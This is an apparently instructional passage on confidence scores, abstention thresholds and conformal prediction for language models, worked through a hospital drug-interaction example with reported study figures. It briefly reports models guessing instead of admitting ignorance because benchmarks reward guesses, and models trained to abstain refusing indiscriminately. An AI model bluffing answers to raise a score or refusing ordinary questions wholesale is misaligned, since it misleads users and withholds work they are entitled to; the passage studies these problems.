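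Asking a model to check its own answer can give a better confidence score than word probabilities, but not always. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered half of a set of school science questions. Choosing that half by self-check instead of average word probability reduced the error rate from 46.2% to 32.1%. The gains were much weaker on questions designed around common misconceptions, where a model that has learned the misconception is likely to rate its own wrong answer as correct. On those questions, a simpler score, the total of the word probabilities, did better than the self-check in a larger Qwen model.

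Stated confidence has the advantage that anyone can ask for it. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested it on 17 tasks with three open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They also tested agreement, and a simple average of the two:

| Subject | Stated confidence, one answer | Agreement, two answers | Both, two answers | Both, eight answers |
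|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and technology | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.770 |
| Law (one of the humanities tasks) | 0.574 | 0.614 | 0.654 | 0.681 |

A second answer is worth generating in most subjects, but the next six add much less. Agreement between two answers does poorly on its own, partly because they can only match or differ, which leaves most questions with tied scores. In law, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, and even eight answers gave an AUROC of only 0.681. A score may therefore work less well on a law firm's questions than on mathematics.

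Commercial models can be worse. On mathematics, *When Words Fall Short* (2026) tested the stated confidence of two small, cheap commercial models and reports AUROCs of 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A purpose-trained estimator scored 0.878. The estimator had an advantage because its training questions came from one of the three sets used in the test, but the commercial models' scores are low regardless.

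Many models state nearly the same confidence every time. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables, and four had average stated confidence between 95% and 99%. The fifth, a Gemini model, averaged 88.9%, and its confidence scores distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones well, with an AUROC of 0.812. Asking it instead to judge whether its answer was true reduced the AUROC to 0.507, though this method had better distinguished correct from incorrect answers in other models.

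In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) found both patterns in leading models from this year. Each model answered 41 questions about financial documents three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more and got 82.9% right, so a threshold of 90 would have accepted them all. Anthropic's Fable 5 was right on 94.8% of the 97 answers it rated 90 or more, but on only 65% of the 20 it rated in the eighties. Accepting only the 97 would have cut the error rate among accepted answers from 10.6% to 5.2%. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, and newer versions have replaced both models.

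*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on mathematical proofs and found that most overstated their accuracy by the widest margin when they claimed the highest confidence. GPT-5.2 was the exception, with a calibration error of only 0.008 at that level. The paper concludes that accepting only high-confidence answers would be unsafe for the other models. That is right for a user who takes the stated confidence at face value. But calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a deployer who counted the mistakes among the high-confidence answers might still find them few enough to accept.

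Internal probes have some of the best results. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's program will pass its tests before the model starts writing it. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 when predicting from the length of the request alone. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 for detecting answers that contain unsupported claims. Those probes were calibrated for a mix in which 34.9% of answers had such claims. Their calibration worsened when the share was different, so a deployer would have to set its own threshold.

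*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that probes carry over between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual question, but fail on very different ones. Probes also need access to the model's internal activity. A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see this activity, so it has only stated confidence, repeated answers and sometimes word probabilities.

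### Why models guess

A model that answered "I don't know" at the right times would do some of this sorting itself. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why models often guess instead. Developers first train a model to predict text, which teaches it patterns such as spelling much better than isolated facts. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

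Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes many fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

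Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how it will be scored. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). This is Chow's rule in another form. At the hospital, accepting a right answer saves a $40 review and accepting a wrong one loses $1,960, which is 49 times as much. Setting *L* to 49 gives a threshold of 98%, the same as a 2% limit on errors.

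On SimpleQA, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more when told of higher penalties for wrong answers, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better to answer nothing.

In one simple check, the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. With no penalty mentioned, GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% of questions to 42%, and its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. An accuracy table would show only the seven-point drop in right answers. For a user who needs to avoid errors, the more useful result is that the error rate among accepted answers fell from about 47% to 25%.

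Developers can also reward a model during training for declining to answer, but Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, warn that too much reward makes it refuse indiscriminately. They prefer to leave the model unchanged and accept only answers whose score, based on the model's internal activity, passes a threshold. Their method had the best average result of those they compared on six sets of questions, but 25% of the answers it accepted were still wrong.

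Zhang and colleagues asked whether training a model to abstain works better than applying a confidence threshold to its answers. They studied TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and usually scores abstentions at zero. At the same answer rate, the TruthRL model made fewer errors than the original model with a threshold. The improvement came from better answers, not from better choices about which questions to decline. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong, about the same share as with semantic entropy.

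They then trained models only to answer accurately and used a probe to decide which answers to accept. This approach had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average across all 27. The advantage is small, but a threshold set outside the model is also easier to adjust. When they retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, its answer rate varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings. A hospital that learns its errors do twice as much harm as it thought can raise an outside threshold the same day. But it should count its errors again whenever the provider retrains the model, because accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals.

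### Errors that no threshold removes

A threshold cannot separate a wrong answer from right answers with the same score. Phillips and colleagues found many such errors in the Qwen model, which often gave the same wrong answer every time they asked a question. These wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, as did many right answers.

These confident errors limit how far a threshold can reduce the error rate among accepted answers. On biomedical questions, no entropy threshold could bring Ministral's error rate down to 15% unless the model answered almost nothing. When Phillips and colleagues set a threshold to meet a strict error target on past answers, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target. Adding the probe made a lower error rate possible because it gave different scores to answers with similar entropy.

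Sánchez found confident errors in all six leading models tested. When the relevant financial documents were mixed with irrelevant ones, 72% of the wrong answers that came with a confidence score had a score of 80 or more. Sánchez's grading program had rejected some right answers because of their wording, but even under a revised grading, a threshold of 80 would have accepted about half of these errors.

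In the drug example, suppose all 5,000 answers in the top group had a score of exactly 100. Because 15 of them are wrong, no threshold could bring the error rate among accepted answers below 0.3%. The hospital could ignore this if its limit were 2%. But if every wrong answer cost $20,000, the limit would be 0.2%, and no threshold could meet it. Accepting the top group would cost $300,000 in errors to save $200,000 in reviews. Dong and Shinnou's procedure would then report that the target is unattainable, and the hospital would have to find another signal to sort those 5,000 answers or review all of them.

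## What conformal prediction guarantees and what it does not

With a confidence threshold, the hospital can either accept the system's answer or refer the question. Conformal prediction adds a third option, a set of possible answers such as "safe" and "safe with monitoring". The hospital chooses in advance how often the sets should contain the right answer, and a theorem guarantees that rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds for any model, however inaccurate. But it applies only to the average over many cases, and much of the research since has been about how far it can be narrowed towards a single case.

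### The procedure

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. Suppose the hospital's system puts each pair of drugs into one of four categories ("safe", "monitor", "reduce the dose" and "avoid") and gives each category a probability. The hospital wants its sets to contain the right category 90% of the time, so the allowed miss rate, α, is 0.1.

1. The hospital collects *n* past cases with known answers that played no part in training the model. Here *n* is 99.
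2. It scores how badly the right answer fitted the model in each case. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the system gave to the right category, so a right category with a probability of 80% scores 0.20.
3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up. Since 100 × 0.9 is 90, this is the 90th score.
4. For each new pair of drugs, it returns every category that scores no higher than the cut-off.

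If the 90th score is 0.75, each set contains every category with a probability of at least 25%:

| Safe | Monitor | Reduce the dose | Avoid | Answer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 4% | 2% | 1% | Safe |
| 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% | Safe, monitor |
| 32% | 28% | 27% | 13% | Safe, monitor, reduce the dose |

With a poor model, the sets still include the right category 90% of the time, but they have to be large. If the scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of categories, big enough to include the right one that often. For this reason, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

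The procedure also needs at least nine past cases for a 90% target, 99 for a 99% target, and 999 for a 99.9% target. With only eight cases and a 90% target, the cut-off would be the ninth-smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so every set contains all four categories.

### Why it works

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the past and new cases would not change their joint probability. Independent random draws from one population are exchangeable.

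1. Add the score of the new case's right answer to the 99 old scores. Nobody knows this score yet, but it exists.
2. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list (leaving ties aside).
3. The new set contains the right answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th old score, which means when it is among the 90 smallest of the 100.
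4. The probability of that is 90/100.

For other numbers of cases, the same argument gives a probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). Ties can only raise this probability. The argument uses no facts about the model, so the guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality. The guarantee does require exchangeability, so it lapses if the cases or the model change.

### Luck in the past cases

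In conformal prediction, coverage means the share of cases whose set contains the right answer, not the answer rate. The 90% in the theorem is an average over draws of both the 99 past cases and the new case. But a hospital usually collects its past cases once and then uses the resulting cut-off for months, so its own long-run coverage will be somewhat above or below 90%, depending on which cases it collected.

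*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) analyses how long-run coverage varies with the past cases used for calibration. If cases are independent and scores have no ties, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters *n* + 1 − *l* and *l*, where *n* is the number of past cases, 1 − α is the target coverage, and *l* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. At a target of 90%, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 points with 99 past cases, 1 point with 999 and 0.3 points with 9,999. A hospital with 99 past cases has about a 6% chance of coverage below 85%. With 1,000 cases, coverage has about a 96% chance of falling between 88% and 92%, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024).

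*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that a finite test adds its own randomness, so an auditor who checks the sets will see still more variation. If the hospital used 99 past cases and the auditor checks 100 new ones, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is about 4 percentage points, so finding the right answer in only 84 of the 100 sets would not be good evidence of a problem.

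A hospital that wants assurance about its own cut-off can choose a more cautious one. With 999 past cases, using roughly the 915th score instead of the 900th would give it 95% confidence that its long-run coverage is at least 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this stronger result requires independent draws, not just exchangeability.

### Ninety per cent of whom?

The main limitation is that coverage is also an average over different kinds of new case, and having more past cases does not help with this. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is exactly 90%.

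The hospital also gets nine routine drug questions for every unusual one. Its sets could be right for every routine question and wrong for every question about an infant, and the guarantee would still hold. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25. In a milder case, Vovk points out that men and women can both object to a 5% error rate that averages 10% for men and 0% for women.

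A real system is unlikely to fail one group completely, but uneven coverage is common. Angelopoulos and Bates report that the simple score used above tends to give too little coverage to hard groups and too much to easy ones. They describe an alternative score that adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely category down to the correct one. It adapts better to hard cases but usually produces larger sets.

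### Why no method can certify a single case

The pharmacist would like a guarantee that the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer for this infant, whatever the infant's details. Vovk proved that no useful method can provide this from past cases alone if cases never repeat exactly and the method must work for every possible population. The proof builds on a result in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012).

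Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose some method has 90% coverage for every individual in every population. Take one infant with a specific weight and medical history, and any category, however implausible, such as "avoid" for two harmless drugs.

1. Imagine a second population that is the same as the real one, except that one case in a million is an exact copy of this infant for whom the right answer is "avoid".
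2. In the second population, "avoid" is the right answer for every patient with exactly these details. The method must therefore include "avoid" for them at least 90% of the time.
3. A sample of 1,000 past cases from the second population contains no copies 99.9% of the time. Without any copies, nothing distinguishes it from a sample of the real population.
4. So the method must also include "avoid" for this infant at least 89.9% of the time in the real population. Making the copies rarer brings this figure as close to 90% as we like.

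The same argument applies to the other three categories, so each must appear in the infant's set at least 90% of the time. The set therefore contains at least 3.6 of the four categories on average. A pharmacist could do as well by ignoring the patient and listing all four categories 90% of the time and none otherwise. When the answer is a number, such as a dose, the range has infinite average length.

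A method whose guarantee holds for every individual in every population gives uninformative prediction sets in all of those populations, including ordinary ones.

The hospital can get round the theorem in two ways. If exactly the same case comes up often, it can calibrate on the earlier occurrences. Typed questions sometimes repeat, but the theorem's argument still roughly applies to any question too rare to have appeared among the past cases. The other way is to make an assumption about how patients resemble one another. Lei and Wasserman show that if outcomes change smoothly between similar patients, coverage for each individual can approach the target as the data grow, but the counts cannot establish that outcomes change this way. A provider that offers a certificate for answer 10,001 must be relying on some assumption of this sort, and a buyer can reasonably ask what it is.

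Barber and colleagues tried a weaker target of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, without anyone naming the groups. One crude solution is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Misses then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fell in one group containing a tenth of the cases, that group's miss rate would be at most 5%. This requires ranges wide enough to cover 99.5% of all cases, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can meet the target with ranges that are substantially narrower on average.

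*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results even for estimating only the average or median outcome among patients with exactly the same details.

### Groups named in advance

Conformal prediction can provide coverage for particular groups once someone names them. The hospital runs the procedure separately for routine and unusual questions, which gives each its own cut-off. If the 90th score is 0.60 for routine questions and 0.92 for unusual ones, a routine set contains every category with a probability of at least 40%, and an unusual set every category with at least 8%. The unusual sets will be larger, but both groups get 90% coverage.

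The groups can also be defined by the right answer. A hospital may want "avoid" to appear in the set for 99% of the drug pairs that patients should not take together. To do this, it calibrates a separate cut-off for "avoid", using only past pairs for which that was the right answer. It needs at least 99 such pairs. If one pair in fifty should be avoided, the hospital needs to audit around 5,000 cases to find them.

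When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the most cautious cut-off of any group the case belongs to. A question about ibuprofen for an infant would get the higher of the ibuprofen and infant cut-offs. This protects ibuprofen questions as a group and infant questions as a group, but it guarantees nothing about questions that are both. To protect those, the hospital would have to define them as a group too and find enough of them.

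As with multicalibration, the number and variety of groups also have to stay modest relative to the data. Barber and colleagues show that the guarantee is again no better than the crude solution if the collection of groups is flexible enough to divide almost any 2*n* + 2 cases in every possible way. So conformal prediction gives a valid rate for whichever reference class the hospital chose, but it does not solve the problem of choosing one.

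### Guarantees for other kinds of error

Plain coverage records only whether the output contains the right answer, which is not always the best measure of success. Suppose a system checks a patient's full list of medicines and reports every pair that may interact. Missing one of eight interactions is better than missing all eight, but both count as failures under plain coverage.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe an extension called conformal risk control, which limits the average loss instead. The loss can be any measure with a fixed maximum that never increases as the list gets longer. Here it could be the share of real interactions missing from the list. The hospital looks for the shortest lists that satisfy

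(total loss on the past cases + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new patient. With 99 past patients and a limit of 10%, the total past loss can be at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, at most nine of the 99 past patients can be misses, which again puts the threshold at the 90th score.

The result is still an average, so a 10% loss could mean that nine patients get complete lists and the tenth gets an empty one. The method also cannot directly limit the share of listed pairs that are false alarms, because that share can go up or down as the list grows. Angelopoulos and Bates cover such losses with a separate procedure that runs a statistical test on each candidate threshold.

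### Answers in free text

Conformal prediction suits multiple-choice questions, where the system can score every option. A language model that writes its own answers could produce any text, so there is no complete list of options to score.

One solution is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same and build the set from these groups. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each open question. If none of the ten is right, no cut-off can put the right answer in the set. If this happens for 150 of 999 past questions, the miss rate cannot go below 15%, and reaching 90% coverage would require more samples or a better model. Wang and colleagues keep such questions in the past cases. Some researchers drop them, which makes the results look better but leaves past cases that no longer resemble the questions users will ask.

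Mohri and Hashimoto proposed a different approach in 2024, called conformal factuality. It shortens an answer until what remains is probably all true. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. A program splits each past answer into separate claims. "Paris is the capital of France and was founded in the 3rd century BC" becomes two.
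2. Each claim gets an uncertainty score, and a checker marks it true or false.
3. For each past answer, the program finds the lowest uncertainty score of any false claim. Keeping only the claims below that level would have left nothing false.
4. It sorts these levels and picks a cut-off low enough for the target. With 99 past answers and a 90% target, this is the tenth-lowest level.
5. It removes every claim in a new answer whose uncertainty is above the cut-off.

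The proof is the same as before. The new answer's level is equally likely to take any of 100 places, and 90 of them are above the cut-off, so there is a 90% probability that all the remaining claims are true. An answer with no claims left also counts as a success, so the guarantee does not ensure a useful answer.

Rubashevskii and colleagues tested the method on eight kinds of subject, with 300 long answers for each, and a target of 80%. A single cut-off met the target overall but not for each subject. They then trained a small network to predict from the question how strict the cut-off should be, and calibrated the adjusted scores on separate data. The results for the open model Gemma 3 12B show the share of answers with no false claims left:

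| Subject | Single cut-off | Adaptive cut-off | Separate cut-off per subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% |

Across all eight subjects, the average distance from the target fell from 6.5 points to 0.9. The adaptive method did almost as well as separate cut-offs, without using information about the subject. But only the overall 80% is proven. The even results across subjects are an experimental finding, and they varied more between random splits of the data than the single cut-off's results did.

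Both methods removed about 81% of the true claims along with the false ones, and Gemma's answers were left with fewer than five claims on average. So many true claims were lost largely because even the best uncertainty score tested was only moderately good at picking out false claims. A better score would let more true claims through. A user who wants a short list of safe facts might accept this loss, but someone who needs a full account of a patient's options would not.

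The guarantee also depends on how accurately the checker labels claims. GPT-4o marked the claims as true or false, and when people rechecked 40 of them, their labels mostly matched. Most of GPT-4o's mistakes were true claims marked as false, which makes the method too strict.

### The answers a system chooses to give

A hospital may decide to act only when a set contains a single answer and refer the rest. The 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together, not to the single-answer sets alone. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets contain one answer and the other 400 contain all four possible answers. A set with all four always includes the right one, so all 100 misses that the guarantee allows can fall among the single-answer sets. One in six of the answers that the hospital acts on would then be wrong.

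Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of each size, which would reveal this. The hospital could use half of its past cases to fix the cut-off. It could then measure the error rate among single answers directly on the other half, as it could for any other group of questions.

Some methods that let a language model abstain limit the chance that it both answers and is wrong. Xu and colleagues object that users care about how often the answers it does give are right. A model that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong has a 5% chance of answering any given question wrongly, but nobody should rely on its answers.

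Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to derive a guaranteed minimum for the more useful figure, the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose 600 of 1,000 past answers were right, and a threshold accepts 500 answers, including 450 of the right ones. That share is then 0.75 × 0.6/0.5, or 90%, and their formula gives a minimum of almost exactly 90%. But the formula treats the observed accuracy of 60% as the model's true accuracy, which could easily be a few points lower. With 50 errors in 500 accepted answers, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 12.5%, so the hospital can be confident only that at least about 87.5% of accepted answers are right.

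Dong and Shinnou use an upper limit of this kind to set the threshold, and they also allow for the number of thresholds tried. If the hospital considers 20 thresholds and wants 95% confidence overall, it calculates each limit at 99.75% confidence. For 15 errors in 5,000 accepted answers, this raises the limit from just under 0.5% to about 0.6%, a small increase in return for being able to pick the best threshold afterwards.

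They tested the method on seven older open models, splitting the questions at random into past and new cases 100 times. These are some of the results on trivia questions, with a limit of 5% on the accepted-answer error rate:

| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Answer rate | Accepted-answer error rate | Splits with no acceptable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 0 |
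| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 4.2% | 0 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 67.0% | 3.9% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 34 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 5.7% | 99 |

The method worked well for the better models, which still answered more than 60% of questions. However, the experiments did not correct for trying many thresholds. Dong and Shinnou justify this omission by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, but such a test is valid only if it stops at the first failure, and their published algorithm continues past it. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover these results, although the average error rates suggest that the omission did little harm here.

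In the last row, Vicuna-7B got a threshold in only one of 100 splits, and its error rate there was above the limit. On a set of commonsense questions, Vicuna-13B got one in 14 splits, and its error rate in those averaged 5.5%. These figures rest on too few accepted answers to prove much, but we should expect this pattern. The guarantee counts "no acceptable threshold" as a success, so it can hold overall even if most of the thresholds that do appear are bad. For a weak model, a threshold may appear only when the past cases happen to contain unusually few errors. A hospital that keeps drawing new samples until it gets a threshold will be selecting for such unrepresentative samples.

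## When the cases or the model change

Every threshold and conformal cut-off comes from past cases, and its guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the past ones and the system stays the same. Suppose the hospital opens a children's ward after auditing its 10,000 drug questions, and unusual questions rise from 10% to 40% of the total. The system is still right on 99% of routine questions and 79% of unusual ones, but its overall accuracy falls from 97% to 91% (0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 79%), so its error rate triples.

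### Four kinds of change

Let *x* be a question, with everything the system receives about the case, and let *y* be the right answer. The record can go out of date in four ways:

| Change | What is new | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of questions, P(*x*) | The chance of each right answer to a given question, P(*y* given *x*) | More questions about infants |
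| Label shift | How often each answer is right, P(*y*) | What questions with a given right answer look like, P(*x* given *y*) | A new clinic combines drugs more dangerously |
| Concept shift | The right answers to given questions, P(*y* given *x*) | Often the mix of questions | Research shows that a "safe" pair does harm |
| Model change | The system's answers or confidence scores | Often the questions and their right answers | The provider replaces the model but keeps the product name |

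Label shift can make an answer less trustworthy even if the system is as good as ever at telling cases apart. Suppose a simpler system only flags drug pairs that patients should avoid. It flags 90% of those pairs and mistakenly flags 2% of the others. If one pair in fifty is dangerous, 0.2% of the unflagged pairs are dangerous. If one pair in ten is dangerous, 1.1% of the unflagged pairs are, so a pharmacist who relies on the absence of a flag is wrong about five times as often.

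In practice, several things often change at once. A children's ward brings new questions, and it may also bring more dangerous pairs and doctors who record their cases differently.

### Correcting for a new mix of questions

Covariate shift is the easiest change to repair, because the old cases still show how well the system does on each kind of question. The hospital only has to reweight them. Unusual questions have risen from 10% to 40% of the total, so each past one counts as four. Routine questions have fallen from 90% to 60%, so each past one counts as two-thirds. The reweighted record gives the correct 91% without any new audits.

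Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied the same idea to conformal prediction. Suppose the hospital's answer sets contain the right category for 92% of routine questions and 72% of unusual ones, which averages 90% under the old mix. Under the new mix, coverage drops to 84%. Weighted conformal prediction restores the 90% as follows:

1. Give each past case a weight equal to the likelihood ratio, which is how common such cases are now divided by how common they were.
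2. Give the new case its own weight and place it at the top of the list, as if its score were infinite.
3. Go up the sorted scores until the weights passed add up to 90% of the total. The score reached is the cut-off.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test cases, so they knew the exact weights. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

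Coverage also varied more from split to split, because weighting makes a record effectively smaller. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective size as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this rule, 1,000 past drug questions count as 500 after the ward opens. If only 1% of them had been unusual, they would count as about 61. If none had been, weighting could not help, because the record would contain no such questions.

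Formal guarantees can be much more pessimistic than this rule. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where one rare kind of case becomes about 21 times as common and the rest hardly change. A guarantee that scales with the largest weight reduces the effective size of the record by a factor of about 21, whereas the rule of thumb reduces it by less than a quarter.

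A hospital can count infants, but measuring how much more common a particular free-text question has become is harder. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimate the weights from the text. A program turns each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier learns to tell old questions from new ones. Past questions that the classifier finds similar to new ones get high weights. They also cap the new question's own weight, because a very large weight would put every possible answer in the set.

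Researchers calibrated 16 open models on one exam subject and tested them on another, using all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that the set of answers given for a question should include the correct one 90% of the time. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and several models fell short on more than half of the pairs. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage and enlarged the answer sets only modestly, though some pairs still fell short. Reweighting requires a batch of questions from the new subject, but not their answers. The models tested are several generations old, so the size of the shortfall may differ today.

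Wang and colleagues changed the confidence score instead of the weights, using information from the model's internal layers. When they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, their method's miss rate averaged 11.9% across five models, compared with 14.4% for an existing method. They do not claim that this restores the guarantee.

Label shift has a similar repair, which weights past cases according to their right answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the two repairs as one strategy with different likelihood ratios. The hospital can also estimate the new frequency of dangerous pairs without checking any, if the simpler system still flags 90% of dangerous pairs and 2% of the others. If it now flags 10.8% of all pairs, and the share of dangerous pairs is *q*, then 0.9*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*) = 0.108, so *q* is 10%. A concept shift or a model change could alter the 90% and 2% rates and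 make this estimate wrong.

### When nobody knows what has changed

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, asked how much coverage a method can lose when the change is unknown. They give past case *i* a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and prove that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / (1 + Σ *w*ᵢ).

Here *d*ᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence of cases would change if past case *i* and the new case swapped places. It is the total variation distance between the original and swapped distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event. If the cases are independent, *d*ᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the two cases.

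The bound explains why recent cases deserve more weight. Suppose cases from *k* months ago differ from today's by *k* percentage points. A hospital that gives equal weight to two years of cases could lose up to 25 points of coverage, while one that uses only the last three months could lose up to 4. However, using only three months leaves a smaller record. In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction stayed far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while a version that gave recent cases more weight stayed close to the target.

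Nobody can calculate this bound for a real deployment, because the distances depend on right answers that are not yet known. It can also be very loose. For the children's ward, it allows a loss of about 30 points, but the actual loss was 6. A stricter version compares only the scores and can be much tighter. Unlike estimated weights, fixed weights leave the guarantee intact if nothing has changed.

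If the right answers arrive soon after each prediction, a system can correct itself as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the allowed miss rate after every case:

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*).

α is the target miss rate, α*ₜ* is the rate used for case *t*, and err*ₜ* is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and their step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 points, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so nine successes cancel one miss.

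The long-run miss rate then approaches 10% however the cases change, even if an adversary chooses them. If the working rate falls below zero, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss, so a run of misses always ends. After *T* cases, the observed miss rate is within 181/*T* of the target. That is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases but 18 after 1,000, so the guarantee allows a miss rate as high as 28% at that point.

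Gibbs and Candès used adaptive conformal prediction to predict how much share prices would swing. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the ordinary method failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version kept coverage near 90% over two-year windows. The paper shows four shares, chosen because the ordinary method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve that Gibbs and Candès examined.

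Share prices suit this method because the outcome is known the next day, but a pharmacist may never learn whether an answer was right. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, not any particular answer. Gibbs and Candès also proved a result about shorter periods, but it assumes that the size of the shift is known, that the cases follow a particular statistical model and that nobody refits the prediction model. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), drops all three assumptions as unrealistic.

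Forcing the average to stay too close to its target makes the prediction sets worse even when nothing changes. If every set had exactly a 90% chance of being right, the number of misses in 10,000 cases would still vary by chance around 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. A method that must always stay within 10 of the expected number has to make its sets too large after too many misses and too small after too few. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that a method can do about as well on stable data as ordinary conformal prediction if it allows deviations at least as large as these chance fluctuations, which grow with the square root of the number of cases, but not if it allows less. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step size allows as little deviation as possible. The paper suggests running the ordinary method and intervening only when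 the total number of misses is about to leave its permitted range.

### The same name, a different system

None of these weights corrects for a change in the system. A provider can change a model's behaviour without retraining it, for example by adjusting its temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. Suppose the hospital's system rates a pair of drugs 55% "safe", 30% "monitor", 10% "reduce the dose" and 5% "avoid". With a cut-off of 25%, the set contains "safe" and "monitor". Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them, giving 75%, 22%, 2% and 1%. "Monitor" drops out of the set, although the model ranks the categories as before.

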